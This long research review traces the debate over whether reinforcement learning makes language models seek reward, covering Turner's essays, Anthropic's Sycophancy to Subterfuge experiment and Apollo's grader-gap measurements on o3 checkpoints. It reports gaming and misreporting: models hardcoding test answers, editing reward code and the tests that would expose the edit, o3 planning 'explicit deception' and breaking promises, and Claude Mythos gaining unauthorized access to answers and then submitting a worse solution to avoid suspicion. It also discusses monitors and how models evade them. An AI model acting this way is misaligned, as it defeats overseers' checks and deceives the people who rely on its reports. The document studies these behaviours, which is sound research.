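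Greenblatt himself had doubts about the story. He thought it very unlikely that a model would care about the number stored in a data centre. He also thought a basic precaution might stop a model that pursues whatever earned reinforcement. People could label examples of bad actions, train a second copy of the model to recognize them, and have it watch the first. If models learn to do what scored well, the second copy should learn to flag bad actions. This works only for actions that people could recognize as dangerous, and the first model might try to trick the second.

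Turner's argument therefore weakens one step in Cotra's story, the one from "Alex would get more reward this way" to "Alex wants reward and will seize it." The second branch, in which Alex seeks reward only as a means, doesn't use that step. Ngo's main worry was close to this branch, since he expected goals more concrete than reward to drive a model to seek power.

Turner also rejects the second branch, but he needed a different argument. Cotra's point that many goals fit the same perfect record resembles an explicit counting argument from other researchers, who said that more goals fit a scheming model than an honest one, so training will probably produce a schemer. In his 2024 memo, Turner adapted a rebuttal from two critics of that argument. Far more functions memorize a set of addition problems than perform addition in general, yet a network trained on 992 four-digit problems did learn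 to add. The rebuttal shows that counting possible goals is a bad way to predict what training produces, but not that Alex's goals would be kind or narrow.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Ngo also thought the title of Turner's essay caused some of the confusion. He preferred to separate what the learning algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy optimizes, and to avoid asking what "the agent" optimizes. An engineer can say that an algorithm maximizes reward without making any claim about the trained network's goals, just as a biologist can say that evolution selects for genetic fitness without making any claim about human motives.

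Turner accepted that capable agents would think about reward. He had written that reward does not "magically" produce such thoughts, and he changed the word to "automatically". Ngo then asked why reward couldn't also become an end for models, if everyone expects it to become important to them as a means. The boundary between the two is blurry in people, who often come to value money or status for its own sake. Turner's 2022 account had no worked-out answer to this question.

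A harsher critic later called the essay harmful and argued that it applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. The critic said that humans and language models do optimize reward, and that this is why Anthropic's Claude games its tests. When another reader asked for evidence, the discussion turned to a longer answer in which the same critic took the more moderate position that a model-free algorithm may produce something that optimizes reward, and a model-based one may produce something that doesn't.

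The critic is right that Turner had narrowed his claim, but it still covers some methods that companies have used on language models, so that class of methods is hardly obsolete. The starting network has changed, though: a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about graders and rewards, so knowing which algorithm is used isn't enough to tell what the model will pursue.

### Turner's answer to "reward hacking"

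By 2025 language models were often gaming their tests, for example by writing code that returned the expected answers without doing the calculation. People asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He nearly agreed, and drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed. He then decided that his essay had been about something else, and explained why in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*.

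Turner traces the confusion to a 2016 definition of "reward hacking" by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which he reads as covering two different behaviours. One is specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as hardcoding test answers. The other is what Turner calls reward optimization, where a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for whatever input its reward model scores highest. Turner says that almost all the behaviour people have observed is specification gaming. He often found it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he says cut corners more than any other model he had used.

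His evidence about tampering comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The fully trained model tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). In 7 of the 45, it also tried to avoid getting caught, such as by changing the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

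Turner gives the figure as 8 in 33,000, which is close to the number of concealed cases and well below the total. Even with the correct total, the result doesn't support the idea that the model was set on getting reward, since it left the code alone more than 99.8% of the time after training designed to lead it toward tampering. But comparison with the untrained model shows that rewarding ordinary gaming produced a small amount of reward tampering that nobody had rewarded, so the two behaviours are less separate than Turner's division suggests.

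A low rate of tampering is also weak evidence about motives. Turner notes that an agent can choose actions because they bring reward without touching the reward code, and he knows of no reliable test for this. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough, because a model that writes that it should do something to get higher reward may just mean "do well", or may be imitating what it has read about AI systems. It may also seek reward as a means to something else, or value it as an end.

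### What Turner took back

Turner withdrew one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began pursuing it early in training, when it would not yet have a concept of reward. People, for example, come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have some reward-focused thoughts that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner says he missed this because he didn't yet understand language models deeply and was used to picturing a robot with a person pressing its reward button.

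In the toy calculation, pretraining could move a network from the one-in-a-million case toward the 50% case. How far it moves a real model is an empirical question, but the concession removes much of the original reason to expect other motives to become established first.

It is one of three reasons Turner gives for thinking reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that pretrained models may absorb the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and then act on it once they see themselves as smart AIs. The third is that he now thinks it is much easier for developers to give models the goals they choose, so a developer could make a model prioritize reward by telling it to or training it to.

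He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer "spontaneously", and has published conditions that would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a system that meets all of these:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time across a diverse range of tasks.
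- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is that any such behaviour would come from stories about AI behaving badly. To refute it, researchers could, for instance, find the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, or show that it persists after they reliably remove the stereotypes found in those stories.

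The third condition makes the claim narrower than the original essay's, because Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer didn't require tampering. A model that reliably hardcoded test answers when honest work would have earned nothing could have met that definition, but under the new conditions it would count only as gaming the specification. Deceiving the grader does meet the third condition, and Cotra's Alex deceives its raters throughout training. If Alex's choices met the 70% threshold, the laboratory part of Cotra's story would refute Turner's prediction even without a takeover.

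### Does the distinction matter in practice?

One commenter on Turner's restatement doubted that the difference between gaming a test and wanting the reward for its own sake matters much in practice. Both lead to nearly the same behaviour, except in the rare case where a model can overwrite the reward number directly, and a deployed model may not have a reward signal to overwrite. The commenter's claim that training makes an AI "want to get reward" means only that the AI does things an untampered reward function would score highly.

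Another participant replied that developers who were confident they had a true reward optimizer would plan quite differently. They could worry less about the model having an unknown goal of its own, but would need to work harder to secure the reward mechanism. The participant added that the reward signal might continue after release if companies keep training their models while they are in use. The first commenter accepted this last point, but thought a model would learn to want control of the signal only if it had encountered a chance to control it during training, which seemed unlikely in a well-built system. Someone else found it quite plausible that models would care about the literal reward, because many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably.

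Some cases are also hard to classify. In one, a model that was supposed to speed up a program overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. It had changed the measurement, which looks like reward tampering, but not the function that turned the measurement into a reward. One commenter treated the timer as an input, like a camera, so they counted this as specification gaming. But in Cohen and colleagues' magic-box example, an agent does much the same thing by putting a piece of paper in front of its camera, and they regarded that as the beginning of a catastrophe.

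Another comment on the restatement discussed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The commenter thought o3 really wanted to "solve the task" in some coding situations, and would tamper with the testing code in ways that training had not specifically rewarded. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, or that this drive extended far beyond coding, and so agreed with Turner that the evidence was against pure reward optimizers. But what o3 treated as solving the task was closer to what earns reward than to what its users intended. The commenter expected that if this tendency grew with capability, it would make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer would.

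## Measuring and modelling reward-seeking (December 2025 to December 2026)

Whether more training strengthens a drive like o3's depends on whether the drive correlates with high scores. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research built a general account of AI motives on this idea, called the behavioral selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which they define as a computation within the AI "that influences the AI's actions" (quoted in Betley 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). Their example, taken from Turner, is a pattern that grabs trash whenever it appears near the centre of view. In the model, training gives more influence to patterns that correlate with reward. Motives are patterns too, so a wish to tidy the room and a wish for reward compete for influence in the same way.

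The simplest equation for this competition is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. The log-odds of a motive grow at a rate equal to its reward advantage, which is the average reward the model earns when it acts on the motive minus the average when it doesn't. Suppose a model initially acts on a wish for reward in 5% of its attempts. With no advantage, the share stays at 5% however long training lasts. With an advantage of 0.1, it reaches 50% after about 29 units of time and 95% after about 59.

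Turner's and Christiano's intuitions can therefore both hold, under different conditions. If reward and task completion always coincide, wanting reward brings no advantage, so selection doesn't make it spread. Wanting reward earns slightly more reward, and eventually takes over, if the grader makes mistakes that the model can foresee. However, the equation overstates how quickly rare motives spread. A motive that starts in one attempt in a million reaches 50% after only 138 units. In the policy-gradient calculation for Christiano's argument, such a motive took tens of thousands of times as long as a common one, because the network hardly ever tried it.

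A motive can also spread without helping at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology, describes how any trait of a model's responses changes in training:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of (how many times likelier the update made each response) and (how strongly that response shows the trait)

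If 5% of responses flatter the user and an update makes each of them 1.1 times as likely, flattery rises to 5.5%, even if the grader scored only accuracy. Similarly, if a model's more careful reasoning also tends to mention the grader, rewarding careful answers will make mentions of the grader more common.

Soubki and colleagues first trained a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, rewarding only quality. Traits designed to correlate with quality became more common, traits designed to correlate with poor quality became rarer, and a trait that no answer displayed could not change. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user, rewarding correct answers whether or not the hint was right. The equation closely tracked how far wrong hints swayed the model. This match is less impressive because the equation needs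 the probabilities after each update as an input. It can account for a change that has happened, but by itself it doesn't forecast which traits will grow.

Redwood's researchers think selection would favour other motives besides reward. They use "fitness-seeker" for a model that pursues something closely tied to being selected in training, such as reward, a grader's approval or having its behaviour reinforced. Models with any of these aims can score equally well, as can a model that seeks reward to protect some lasting goal, as in the second branch of Cotra's story, or one with a well-tuned mixture of narrower motives. The training record alone can't distinguish them, so predicting a model's motives also requires judging which ones a network is likely to develop. The commenter on Turner's restatement who described o3's drive to "solve the task" thought reinforcement learning might turn sufficiently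 capable AIs into fitness-seekers, at least partly.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, asked when reasoning about reward should prevail over simply learning each task. His toy model, in *Physics of RL* (2026), sorts an AI's attempts into two kinds. In one, the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it relies on skills specific to the task. Whichever kind scores better becomes more common, and each improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, so neither has to become dominant.

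On a single task, reward-seeking can win out over a task-specific skill in two ways. It may score better from the start, which Meinke calls a skill gap, while the task-specific skill improves too slowly to catch up. Or the two may start level, with reward-seeking improving faster (higher "learnability"). Suppose a model writes code that is graded by hidden tests. If guessing what the tests check raises its early success rate from 40% to 60%, the model will guess more often and get better at guessing, and it will practise ordinary programming less. But if it quickly learns to program almost perfectly, guessing no longer gives it an advantage and it stops shifting toward guessing.

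The variety of tasks matters because of transfer, which is how much practice on one task helps on another. Working out what a grader rewards might help with both spreadsheets and chess puzzles, while a trick for chess puzzles helps only with those. In the model, adding tasks speeds up the learning of skills that transfer. If reward-seeking has a skill gap on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills, enough variety lets it win even from a very low starting rate. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the number of tasks required by roughly the same factor.

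Turner's 2022 answer to this worry was that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Meinke's model gives conditions under which that answer fails, but it does not show that real training meets them. Meinke chose the values himself, and he calls several assumptions unrealistic, including the clean split into two kinds of attempt and the rule that getting better at a task never helps the reward-seeking route. He thinks relaxing that rule would make reward-seeking more likely. One reader replied that the model should include a penalty for each skill. If reward-seeking only works by using the task-specific skill, developing that skill further may incur a smaller penalty than also learning to think about graders. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, transfers widely. Variety therefore favours general skills of every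 sort, and reward-seeking has to compete with the useful ones.

In December 2026 Meinke, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that had been mostly verbal. The team checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. If Meinke's hypothesis about task variety holds for the largest training runs, Turner's expectation becomes less likely to hold as companies add more kinds of task, even if it was right about a network trained on a single kind.

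### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

This theory doesn't show whether an existing model seeks reward. Asking the model is unreliable. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because the model may treat the statement as a test. One model appeared to ignore graders when it sided with users against one, but it explained in its reasoning that graders would reward this choice.

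In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo and OpenAI defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They changed those beliefs by further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented a false claim as true. The documents described only what a grader or some other party prefers. They never showed an AI acting on the preference, because the model might simply have copied that behaviour.

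A single false belief would not have been enough to show why a model changed its behaviour. Suppose a model reads that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, when one model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law.

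They therefore trained one copy of each model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy to believe the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, defines the grader gap as how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second. If the first does so in 80% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The researchers repeated this with two other style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of the users.

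To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, and the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader. The failure still makes small gaps hard to interpret.

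### What happened to o3

The main test used four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everything it had read. The trend was clear on short Python problems but weaker or mixed on some more realistic exercises.

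Quotation marks and loops matter little in themselves, so the team also tested what the model did when honesty conflicted with finishing the job. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use an editing tool that it turns out to need. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

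The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its behaviour barely changed when it learned that the grader wanted completion, but it became far more honest when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they mentioned promises so often. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone, and it grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one.

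Across the team's reward-seeking tests, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in their written reasoning about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed this growth. In one selected transcript, however, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, decided that its responses were usually graded on passing tests, and planned what it called "explicit deception".

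The team also measured two models that Redwood had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The smaller increase matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply. Cheating on tests is quite different from deferring to a grader on a point of style, so the result suggests that learning to cheat can strengthen a broader interest in what graders reward. This is evidence against treating gaming a specification and caring about the grader as entirely separate.

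### The attempt with Olmo 3

Outside researchers can't rerun the o3 experiment because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, did publish checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the stage in which automatic checks score the model's answers. On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* on an attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, which did not find it.

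Differences between the setups could have affected the results. The o3 checkpoints span a leading company's capabilities run without safety training. Olmo's RLVR follows a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which may have changed the effect of RLVR. The o3 team adjusted all of the model's weights to instil the false beliefs, while vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Adapters can't fully explain the different results, because the gpt-oss-120b experiments also used them and found large gaps. A more ordinary possibility is that Olmo didn't recall the false beliefs while working, a problem Højmark and colleagues found on some of their own tasks.

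*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two versions of a model from the same family that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The version with more training was roughly twice as likely to remark that it was probably being tested. Together with the null result, this suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more alert to tests without making it defer to graders, though the two studies measured different things. The null result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on automatic checks produces a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about longer and more varied training, where Meinke's model predicts reward-seeking.

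### Does o3 meet Turner's conditions?

It doesn't, although it nearly meets the one about standard reinforcement learning. The false documents gave the model new beliefs about what earns reward but no examples of pursuing it, and the model's sensitivity to those beliefs grew over an ordinary training run. A sceptic could reply that the documents made graders unusually prominent, but graders were just as prominent for the early checkpoint, which responded much less.

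The 87% figure seems to pass Turner's 70% threshold, but reward and task completion both favoured breaking the promise. The reverse story is a better test. In it, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time, even though that meant leaving work undone that it believed the leadership wanted finished. But the early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time there, so plain honesty must account for part of the 91%. Two honesty tasks also fall short of the diverse range Turner asked for.

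In these tests, o3 also did not try to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise task, it deceived a supervisor but did what it thought the grader wanted. Turner's prediction therefore stands for now, but Christiano's expectation that training would favour choosing actions for the reward they bring has much better support than it had in 2022.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward as an end or as a means. The difference matters for Cotra's story because a model that pleases its graders now to get something else later has a use for long plans, while a model that wants only a good score on its present task has little. The grader gap would be the same for both. In a discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher recalled that people who first read o3's late reasoning often dismissed it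 as "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", and were less worried for that reason. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the Apollo team asks whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, and thinks the case that it does is strongest for a model that seeks reward as a means to a later goal.

### Deliberate reward-seekers, and models that cheat less

Researchers also build reward-seekers on purpose so that they can check their tools against a known answer. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who used synthetic documents to teach a model what reward models prefer and found that it then behaved accordingly. To train a version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the o3 team kept only the attempts that followed the grader's preferences, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader looked like the model's own aim,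 and trained on the result. Such models show that a network can hold this motive and that a measurement can detect it, but not that the motive arises unprompted, since the experimenters put it there. Turner's conditions exclude these models for the same reason.

Counting how often models cheat is a more direct approach, but it measures reward hacking rather than reward-seeking. METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Among other things, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. If a later model cheats much less, it may have come to care about the work, or it may have learned that graders now catch cheats. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees how to hardcode the answers to a test,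 reasons that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking anything. Conversely, an AI that learned to steer a boat in circles for points in a well-known racing game was hacking its reward with no concept of reward.

Some cheating also goes uncounted because the model conceals it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case documented by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Users would benefit from a fall in detected cheating whatever the cause, since they would get more honest work. But the models best at predicting their graders are also the most likely to behave well whenever they expect a check.

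Evidence from inside the network is harder for a model to control. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal representations that distinguished easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and the distinction grew over training. When researchers altered the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The drop in reward means that the model was using what it knew about its grader to score well, although awareness of a grader does not amount to a wish to please it.
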